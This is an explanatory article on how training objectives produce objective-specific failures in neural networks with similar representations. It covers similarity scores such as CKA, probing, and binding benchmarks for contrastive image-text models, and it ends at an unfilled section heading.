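# Failures specific to a training objective in models with similar representations

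## Training objectives, representations and similarity scores

Training makes many small changes to a neural network's internal numbers to optimise a quantity called the training objective. This may be the probability the network gives to the next word of a text, or how closely it matches a photograph to its caption. During training, the network learns to turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Networks with different objectives often arrange the same inputs in similar ways but fail differently. Models that match images with captions tend to confuse which attribute belongs to which object. Models that fill in hidden words write poorly, and models that predict the next word do worse when the right answer is an improbable string.

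*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares two image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers. Both were trained on the same billion web images with their captions, using similar model sizes and amounts of computation. One encoder learned as part of a system that predicts the words of each caption from the image, and the other as part of a system that picks out the right caption from a large batch. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the frozen encoders reached 81.3% and 81.4% with the same kind of small decoder on top. The two systems differed much more on a harder test, choosing between a picture's true caption and one with parts exchanged, such as "red car, blue dog" and "blue car, red dog". The captioning system chose correctly 83.1% of the time and the caption-matching system 63.2%,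 where guessing gives 50%. The captioning system used its text-producing part as well as its encoder in this test, so the gap shows a difference between the two methods but does not yet show that the encoders differ.

Binding is representing which attribute goes with which object, and a pair of descriptions like the two above is called a swap pair. Understanding why one method handles swap pairs and the other mostly does not requires knowing what each objective rewards and how an encoder's output is turned into an answer.

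### Representation, readout and probe

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) defines a representation as a function $f$ that assigns a vector of $n$ numbers to each input. The word can also mean the vector itself, which many papers call an embedding. The vector usually holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and individual positions seldom have a meaning that a person could name.

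A readout is whatever turns a vector into an answer, such as an inner product between two vectors, a classifier, a decoder that writes text, or a procedure that samples words one after another. The readout can discard information that the vector holds, in which case the model fails at a task its representation would have allowed.

A linear probe is a readout that researchers add to a trained network. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its vectors $f(x)$. Each class $c$ gets a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and the probe picks the class with the largest $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$. If the probe can tell red cars from blue cars in new pictures, a weighted sum can extract colour from the vectors. If it fails, the vectors may lack colour information or hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

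The choice of probe can change how two encoders compare. With a linear probe on ImageNet, Tschannen and colleagues found that their captioning encoders performed somewhat worse than the contrastive one. The gap almost vanished with a probe that also learns how to weigh different parts of the image. The researchers suggest that this is because contrastive training ends in a linear step, which may push the classes to become linearly separable, whereas a captioning encoder passes its output to a decoder that does not require linear separability. A probe may therefore favour encoders that were trained with a readout similar to the probe.

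### Three losses

Most objectives take the form of a loss, a number that training pushes down. Three of them matter here.

**The contrastive loss.** The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP is a dual encoder: one network embeds the image, another embeds the caption, and the two meet only in a final inner product. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. For image $i$ the loss is

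$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, so that their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly small differences in cosine count, and CLIP learns it along with everything else. The fraction is the share of the total that falls to the true caption, and it works as a probability. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{caption}}$, does the same in the other direction, with caption $i$ fixed and the images competing. The whole loss is the average of both:

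$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{caption}}\right)$$

If an image in a batch of two has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, then at $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value, the true caption gets a probability of about 0.81 and the loss for this image is 0.21. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value CLIP's training allows, the same cosines give a probability above 0.9999, so the loss can fall very little further once the true caption scores slightly higher than its competitors. Each of CLIP's actual batches held 32,768 pairs, and therefore about a billion mismatched combinations.

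To lower this loss, a model must compute one vector from the image alone and one from the caption alone, so that true pairs score higher than mismatched pairs in the same batch.

Radford and colleagues chose this objective for its efficiency. They first trained a network to predict captions word for word, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occurred. Replacing the simpler network's prediction task with the contrastive task made learning another four times faster. They reasoned that a picture can have many different captions, and that matching a text as a whole is easier than reproducing its exact words.

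**The masked-word loss.** Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a language model to restore hidden words. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a text of $T$ tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Let $M$ be a randomly chosen set of positions and $\tilde{x}$ the text after the tokens at those positions have gone through the hiding procedure. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

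where $p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $i$, out of a vocabulary of 30,000. If the hidden word in "the dog chased the ... up a tree" is "cat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, that word adds 0.51 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

BERT is trained to predict a selected 15% of the tokens. Of these, 80% are replaced with a special mask token, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. They aren't all masked because the mask token never appears in the ordinary text the model is later used on. Masking is necessary because BERT uses context from both sides. In a network with many layers, information about a visible word would reach its neighbours' vectors and, through them, its own prediction, making the task trivial.

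To lower this loss, a model must compute how likely each vocabulary token is at a hidden position, given the visible tokens on both sides.

**The next-token loss.** The terms of the masked-word loss are separate guesses about separate positions, and the loss assigns no probability to the sentence as a whole. A next-token predictor, also called an autoregressive model, does assign one. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution over sequences:

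$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The left side is the joint distribution, the probability of the entire sequence. The right side builds it from one prediction per position, each given only the earlier tokens (for $t=1$ there are none). The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and that sum is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

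Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.05 after "the cat". The three-word sequence then has a probability of 0.0001 and a loss of 9.2. Lowering the next-token loss is the same as raising the probability of whole training texts. During training, the model predicts all the tokens in a text at once, using the true earlier tokens as context for each prediction, while a mask hides the later ones. The captioning systems of Tschannen and colleagues use this loss for all or part of their training and also condition every prediction on the image.

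To lower this loss, a model must compute, at every position, how likely each token is to come next given everything before it.

Models trained with the two language losses can have nearly the same architecture. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, a next-token predictor, and describe the two architectures as almost identical except for which positions each token can attend to.

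### Two similarity scores

Two networks' vectors cannot be compared directly, because the fifth number in one has no counterpart in the other and the vectors may differ in length. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both models and check whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. The kernel of a representation $f$ is the table of inner products $f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$ for all pairs of inputs, and a similarity score measures how closely two kernels agree.

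Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for this purpose. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each number in the first model's vectors, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. Centring means subtracting from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

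$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of one model's inner product times the other's, and the denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels.

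In a toy example, four pictures show a red car, a blue car, a red dog and a blue dog. Model A represents each picture with two numbers, one for the object (1 for car, −1 for dog) and one for the colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). Model B uses only the object number. The numerator of CKA is 16 and the denominator is $\sqrt{32} \times 4$, so the CKA between the two models is 0.71.

CKA stays the same if either model's vectors are rotated or reflected, if their positions are reordered, or if all their numbers are scaled by the same factor. Because CKA centres the vectors, a constant shift doesn't change it either. Unequal stretching does. If model A's colour number is halved to 0.5 and −0.5, the score against model B rises from 0.71 to 0.97, although A still encodes colour perfectly and B does not encode it at all. A linear probe could still read colour from A equally well, since it can double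 the weight on the colour number.

Earlier measures ignored unequal stretching because the next layer of a network can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues rejected this reasoning because training by gradient descent depends on the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random numbers tend to agree on which directions are large. They also proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations when the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are inputs.

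Nearest-neighbour overlap drops most of the distances and keeps only who is close to whom. For each input $i$, let $S_f(i)$ be the set of the $k$ other inputs closest to it in one model, and $S_g(i)$ the same in the other. The score is the average share of common neighbours:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i) \cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 3$, a photograph of a beagle might have a terrier, a fox and a wolf as neighbours in one model, and a terrier, a fox and a sofa in the other. The models share two of the three neighbours, so this photograph contributes 0.67. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours among 1,000 images, so unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

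This score usually measures closeness by angle, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023). It then ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, as CKA does, but a constant shift can alter it by changing the angles. It also ignores any change that leaves each input's set of $k$ neighbours intact, including changes to the order of those neighbours or to the distances to inputs outside the set. Huh and colleagues wanted this tolerance because CKA had shown them only a very weak trend, and they doubted that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates should count.

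Both scores can compare models that take different kinds of input, provided the inputs come in pairs. For example, if one model processes $n$ images and the other processes their $n$ captions, the score measures whether images with nearby representations in the first model have captions with nearby representations in the second.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Using such scores, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their objectives, data or kind of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like those shadows because both derive from the same events in the world. The hypothesis concerns the kernel, the pattern of similarities between inputs, so models can converge even if the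 individual numbers in their representations differ. It makes no direct claim about the models' answers.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, every task and training example is a constraint, and adding constraints leaves fewer representations that satisfy them all. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well.

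The choice of objective does not matter in this account because the common objectives each combine many tasks. Contrastive training produces distances that are useful for many classifications, masked training consists of random reconstruction problems, and next-token prediction covers whatever people write about. However, the argument from size is that larger models with different objectives end up alike if those objectives have similar best solutions, and an objective-specific failure is a reason to suspect that they do not.

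For one family of objectives there is a derivation. Imagine a world of discrete events and a contrastive learner that must tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. Its best representation satisfies

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the pair. Two things that turn up together four times as often as chance would predict get a value of 1.4, and two unrelated things get 0. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, and each image and caption belongs to exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. A learner that sees only images and a learner that reads only captions then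 arrive at the same kernel.

The derivation is sound within its assumptions, but it covers only contrastive learners of this type and pairwise statistics. For masked or next-token training, the case rests on the three looser considerations. Real captions also don't meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect two models to agree only on the information their inputs share.

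Researchers still disagree about how much models' representations converge. Huh and colleagues report a maximum overlap of 0.16 out of 1 between language and vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that mainly the agreement about near neighbours remains after correction for model size.

Models with seemingly similar representations can still give different outputs, as Klabunde and colleagues note, and models with similar outputs can have different representations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) draw on the philosophy of mind to argue that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which a score computed on the states alone leaves out.

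The two encoders at the start sort photographs equally well, but the systems around them differ by twenty points on swap pairs. If two such models have similar representations, their failures could still differ for three reasons. One model's vectors may lack information whose absence barely changes the score, as colour did in the toy case. The vectors may contain the information, but the readout may lose it. Or the test may treat the two models differently.

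## What it takes to blame a failure on the training objective

If the objective explains the captioning system's twenty-point lead on swap pairs, and if the two encoders' representations still look alike, then similarity scores overlook something that objectives do. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Models trained on objective O fail systematically at task F.
2. O causes the failure, and the data, architecture, readout and test do not.
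3. Similarity scores rate these models' representations as close to those of models that do well at F.
4. Therefore objectives have effects that the scores miss.

### Performance and competence

A failed test does not by itself show that a model lacks an ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface, so poor motor control may hide what they know. Fair testing can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and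 short phrases but never the grammar.

Whether a language model "knows" anything is in dispute, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two strings. Both methods test the same grammar, but comparing probabilities often yields better results. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) reports such gaps between methods in four kinds of task, with the widest gaps in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

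To show that models fail systematically, researchers need to find a failure that persists when they remove the incidental demands of the test and recurs when they train the model again.

### A definition and its rivals

An objective-specific blind spot is a systematic failure that researchers can predict from the training objective and that shrinks when they change only the objective. Testing for one requires a matched comparison, in which models differ in objective but share data, size and compute. The comparison by Tschannen and colleagues comes close, but the readout changed along with the objective, so either change could explain the twenty-point difference.

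Other explanations lead to different predictions. If the data lacked the relevant examples, adding them should help under the same objective. If the model was too small, a larger one trained the same way should do better. An architectural limit should persist when the objective changes. For example, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" to the input format, since the model may receive the word as three chunks ("str", "aw" and "berry") instead of letters. A faulty benchmark can hide a failure or show one that isn't there. A captioning model might reject "the grass eats the horse" because the sentence is improbable, whatever the picture shows, so the test should include a baseline that never receives the picture.

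Blaming a failure on architecture is no safer than blaming it on the objective. Firestone describes nine image networks that easily learned to judge whether two shapes touch but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. The researchers who tested them blamed the networks' feedforward design, in which signals travel in only one direction. Funke, Borowski and colleagues later concluded in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that such visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback.

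A failure often has several causes that are all necessary. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes, so it could only guess when the locations changed. The data made location predictive, the loss was low for either rule, and the architecture allowed the shortcut, which a convolutional network would have ruled out by design. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual classification loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that a modified loss can force them to use all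 the available information.

So more than one change might have fixed this failure. The second premise is too strong if it means that the objective causes the failure by itself. Someone defending the premise needs only the weaker claim that, with everything else held fixed, the choice of objective determines whether the failure occurs.

### How a loss produces a failure

A loss may barely reward a distinction. If a model can reach almost the lowest possible loss without telling "red car, blue dog" from "blue car, red dog", training does little to teach it the difference. Adding a modest reward for the distinction should then help a great deal.

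A loss may also train a model's individual predictions without making them consistent with each other. The masked-word loss, for example, doesn't penalize guesses that are each plausible but clash when combined in a sentence. A model can fill each blank well and still write badly, so tests that use one blank at a time won't reveal the problem.

A loss may also reward a tendency that is useful on average but harmful on particular tasks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so the best possible classifier for those data would use it. In such cases, further training on the same loss does not fix the problem, because the harmful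 tendency helps lower the loss. Next-token predictors' bias toward probable text seems to be another example.

### Where a failure can sit

In the grammar example, the test itself produced the failure. When the test is sound, linear probes help show whether the vectors lack the information or the readout fails to use it. But a successful probe proves little if it could have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

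A control task helps show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. For a probe that names parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. No rule of language connects the words to these tags, so the probe must memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising.

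Researchers still use control tasks, but a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes these tasks easier, because the random tag depends on which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. It would have ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, but other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted. To show that the model's own readout fails to use it, researchers have to freeze the representation, replace the readout and check whether the failure shrinks. The dispute over binding in CLIP is about whether the readout fails in this way. A network can also fail to make full use of computations it has learned. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that had formed a general method for a kind of addition while memorised answers still interfered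 with it.

The significance of the four-step argument's conclusion depends on where the failure arises. A similarity score measures only the representation, so a failure that comes from the readout or the test is outside its scope. The conclusion reveals a weakness in the score when the vectors themselves differ in a way that matters for the task but the score stays high.

Even then, calling a score "high" requires a baseline, such as the score between two models that share an objective and differ only in their random starting values. The score also depends on the inputs, so one computed on ordinary photographs is poor evidence about swap pairs. If the score drops on swap pairs, the third premise is false for those inputs.

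### Predicting failures from the objective

A matched comparison tests whether the failure shrinks. Predicting the failure, the other half of the definition, relies on a method that *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls teleological. The method starts from the problem a system developed to solve and derives where the system should do well or badly. For instance, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do outperform scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

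A neural network's failure can come from its training task, its training data or its architecture. The blind spot in human vision, for example, comes from architecture, because the optic nerve leaves the eye at a point that has no light receptors. The objective is still a good place to start, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, because people define it explicitly but have to infer almost everything else about the system.

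The predictions are comparative. McCoy and colleagues expected next-token predictors to be less accurate when the correct answer is improbable than when it is probable, and their experiments confirmed this. They did not expect the models to fail on every improbable answer. A prompt that raises accuracy on improbable answers therefore does not refute the prediction, as long as accuracy remains higher on probable answers under the same prompt.

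The main objection is that a loss does not determine what a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second and guessing gives 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation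 Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that handled syntax better and those that treated sentences as bags of words in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

A gap of twenty points between one of these runs and a single run of a differently trained model could easily be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues propose that a failure caused by a structural conflict between training and use should appear in every run, while one that the training procedure leaves open should vary with the random seed. The BERT results are mixed by this standard, because the runs differed enormously but none did well. Training limited the range of outcomes without determining where each run would fall, so a prediction based on the objective can at most be about that range.

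The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber raise related doubts in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model gives poor instructions for whisking an egg. They add that later training, for example on human feedback, gives a model new objectives. McCoy and colleagues set this later training aside because the next-word phase is much longer and, they conjecture, shapes the model more. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open how much of a failure remains after the later training.

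Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that appeals to next-token prediction are usually made after the fact and could fit any output. This objection is fair when an explanation starts from an observed error and works back to the loss. It has less force against a prediction made beforehand that specifies the direction of the effect and a comparison condition.

### A borderline case

Suppose a firm trains a dual encoder to match a million floor plans with their descriptions, in random batches of 1,000. All the plans show semi-detached houses, so each has a mirror-image twin whose description differs only in the words "left" and "right". The trained model confuses the twins.

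When batches are random, a plan's twin is in the same batch about one time in a thousand. In those cases, a model that ignores left and right gives each of the two descriptions a probability of one half and incurs a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Averaged over all batches, the confusion adds only 0.0007 to the loss per plan. The firm now rearranges the batches so that twins always appear together, without changing the loss formula, the plans or the descriptions. The confusion then adds 0.69 to the loss per plan, and it disappears after retraining.

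The objective is the quantity that training optimises, which here is the average loss over batches. Rearranging the batches changed the objective, because it made the difference between left and right count a thousand times more in that average. The definition therefore classes the confusion as an objective-specific blind spot, though it belongs to the contrastive loss with random batches rather than to the contrastive loss in general. Someone who equates the objective with the formula would instead blame the way the data was presented.

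The conclusion would be less clear if the archive had contained no twins, because the firm would have had to draw new plans, and the fix would have changed the data as well. The firm could then test whether the original archive was sufficient by training a captioning model on it. Such a model incurs a loss of about 0.69 whenever it has to guess between "left" and "right", whether or not the archive contains twins. If the model learned the distinction, the archive must have held enough information to teach it, and the contrastive objective would be to blame, provided the firm had also ruled out the readout.

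## Why contrastive image-text training rewards binding so little

The floor-plan encoder was hypothetical, but dual encoders trained on ordinary web images make similar mistakes. Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure these mistakes.

### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 test items that four experts put together by hand. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model scores all four image-caption pairs. It gets the text score if it scores the right caption higher for each image, the image score if it scores the right image higher for each caption, and the group score if it does both. Random scoring would give 25% on the text and image scores and 16.7% on the group score, which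 requires both true pairs to outrank both false ones, one of six equally likely outcomes.

CLIP's text, image and group scores were 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%, compared with 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5% for crowd workers. Its image and group scores were worse than guessing, as expected of a model that mostly ignores word order. Such a model gives both captions nearly the same score for any image, so it tends to score the same image higher for both captions, which is wrong for one of them. Later contrastive models have improved only a little. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.3% for SigLIP 2-Giant, a much newer dual encoder.

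Winoground is weak evidence against contrastive training in particular. Thrush and colleagues tested models in which words and image regions interact inside the network, and none beat chance on the group score either (the best, VinVL, reached 14.5%). Many items also require more than binding. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) lists items that call for a non-literal reading, for interpreting something like a child's drawing, or for telling apart two photographs from the same series.

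The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) is larger and more narrowly focused. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, using existing annotated photographs. In 28,748 cases the model chooses between captions with swapped attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In another 23,937 it chooses between captions with swapped roles, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would score 50% on both. CLIP scored 62% on attributes and 63% on relations. BLIP, another model built around a contrastive loss, scored 88% on attributes, yet it assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse".

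ARO also tests word order in general by having the model pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. Guessing gives 20%, and CLIP scored 46% and 59% on captions from two collections. CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, and "bag-of-words behaviour" is an approximation.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SugarCrepe* that ARO's wrong captions are often absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without using the image. They compared 17 versions of CLIP with two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, on ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks. A text-only model scored highest on nine of the ten tasks.

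They built SugarCrepe as a replacement. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and people removed any that were true of the image. They then discarded items until right and wrong captions had the higher plausibility and grammar scores equally often. Each of the 7,512 remaining items pairs a right caption with a wrong one that replaces, adds or swaps something. The two text-only models now score about 50%, which is chance, and people score about 99%.

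Swaps are the hardest category. Across the 17 versions of CLIP, accuracy ranged from 50% to 75% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, and from 51% to 67% when it swapped two objects. Scale also helps less with swaps than with the other categories. In one family of models, as training data grew from 13 million to 13 billion examples and the network became almost three times larger, accuracy rose from 57% to 96% on replaced objects but only from 50% to 67% on swapped attributes.

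### Retrieval without word order

Dual encoders had done very well on earlier tests with long, detailed captions, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked how much those tests depended on word order. In the standard retrieval test, a model has to find the caption for an image, or the image for a caption, in a collection of 1,000 or 5,000 captioned photographs. They shuffled the words of every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass is horse the", and ran the test again. They also tried milder changes, such as shuffling only the nouns and adjectives. In a separate version, they kept the captions intact and shuffled the images instead, after cutting each one into four strips or nine patches.

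Most models lost very little accuracy under any of these changes. This is because few of the 5,000 photographs show the same things as any given one, so a list of the things in a photograph is usually enough to identify it.

The experiment shows that retrieval on these collections does not require word order. It does not show that the models fail to represent word order, since they might use it when it is available and manage without it otherwise. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite earlier work that trained contrastive models on unordered words instead of captions, with no significant loss in image classification. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns what training requires.

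Contrastive training is itself a retrieval test in which the batch is the collection being searched. If an image in one of CLIP's batches shows a red car and a blue dog, its true caption competes with 32,767 others. Most mention neither a car nor a dog, some mention one of them, and hardly any mention a car, a dog, red and blue together. A scorer that checks only whether each word fits the image will nearly always rank the true caption first. It cannot distinguish that caption from "a blue car and a red dog", but this raises the loss only if the swapped caption, or one very like it, is in the batch.

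### A bound on the reward for binding

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, turned this argument into a theorem for a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. If $m$ is the score of the true caption minus the score of the wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

A tie ($m = 0$) costs $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and a clear win costs almost nothing. Now take any scorer $S$, however good at binding, and build from it a scorer $\bar S$ that cannot bind at all. To do this, replace the score of each caption with the average score of all captions that use the same object and attribute words. "A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" then always tie. Lo proved that the average loss $L$ rises by at most

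$$L(\bar S) - L(S) \;\le\; (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 \;+\; e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberately supplied swap of the true one. Otherwise, the wrong caption describes a random scene, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the probability that it happens to use the same words as the true caption. $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which $S$ scores a true caption above any caption with different words, and $R$ is the largest difference between the scores $S$ gives to captions with the same words.

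The proof considers two cases. If the wrong caption uses the same words, $\bar S$ scores both captions equally and its loss is $\log 2$, while the loss of $S$ is at least zero, so the difference is at most $\log 2$. This case has probability at most $\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}$. If the wrong caption uses different words, averaging changes each of the two scores by at most $R$, so the margin is still at least $\Delta - 2R$ and the loss is at most $e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$.

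Suppose there are no accidental matches and one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap. The main term is then $0.0001 \times 0.69$, or about 0.00007 nats. If half the wrong captions are swaps, it is about 0.35 nats, which is 5,000 times as much. The exponential term depends on how well the scorer separates captions with different words. If $\Delta - 2R$ is 5, the exponential term is 0.007, which is much larger than the 0.00007 nats in the first case. If $\Delta - 2R$ is 15, the exponential term is negligible. CLIP's low temperature makes large margins easier to reach, because at $\tau = 0.01$ a difference of 0.15 between two cosines gives a margin of 15.

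The theorem shows that a scorer can have almost the lowest possible loss without binding. It makes no assumption about the architecture, so it holds for dual encoders and for any other model trained on this loss. With unlimited capacity, the best possible scorer is again based on pointwise mutual information, as in the derivation by Huh and colleagues. That scorer does separate swaps, because pictures of red cars and blue dogs seldom come with the swapped caption. Lo leaves open which of the nearly equal solutions training finds.

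Lo also leaves open the version with many wrong captions, which CLIP uses, and the difference matters. In a batch of 32,768, a rate of one swap in 10,000 would put about three swaps of each caption into every batch, and a scorer that ignored pairing would have a much higher loss. Swaps have to be much rarer than that for CLIP's reward for binding to be tiny. At one in a billion, a given caption's swap would appear in about one batch out of 30,000. Rates that low are plausible for captions of any length, and Lo treats the rate at web scale as vanishing, but the argument for CLIP depends on this estimate as well as on the theorem.

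Getting the binding backwards also adds little to the loss. Suppose a scorer that binds correctly is reversed, so that it scores every caption as if the attributes had been exchanged. It still does well on captions with different words, because whether the words fit the image doesn't depend on the binding. The loss rises only on swaps, where a margin of $m$ becomes $-m$ and the increase is exactly $m$, since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$. Averaged over all wrong captions, the extra loss is about $\pi$, the fraction that are swaps, times the mean margin on swaps. With one swap in 10,000 and a mean margin of 2, this is 0.0002 nats.

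A contrastive model could therefore end up ranking the wrong caption higher without training doing much to correct it. This may be why some models score below 50% on ARO's relations, where a scorer that ignored word order should score about 50%. FLAVA, one of the models Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested, scored 25%. However, a weak penalty for reversed binding only allows such scores, and a bias toward certain sentences regardless of the picture could also produce them.

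### The matched comparison

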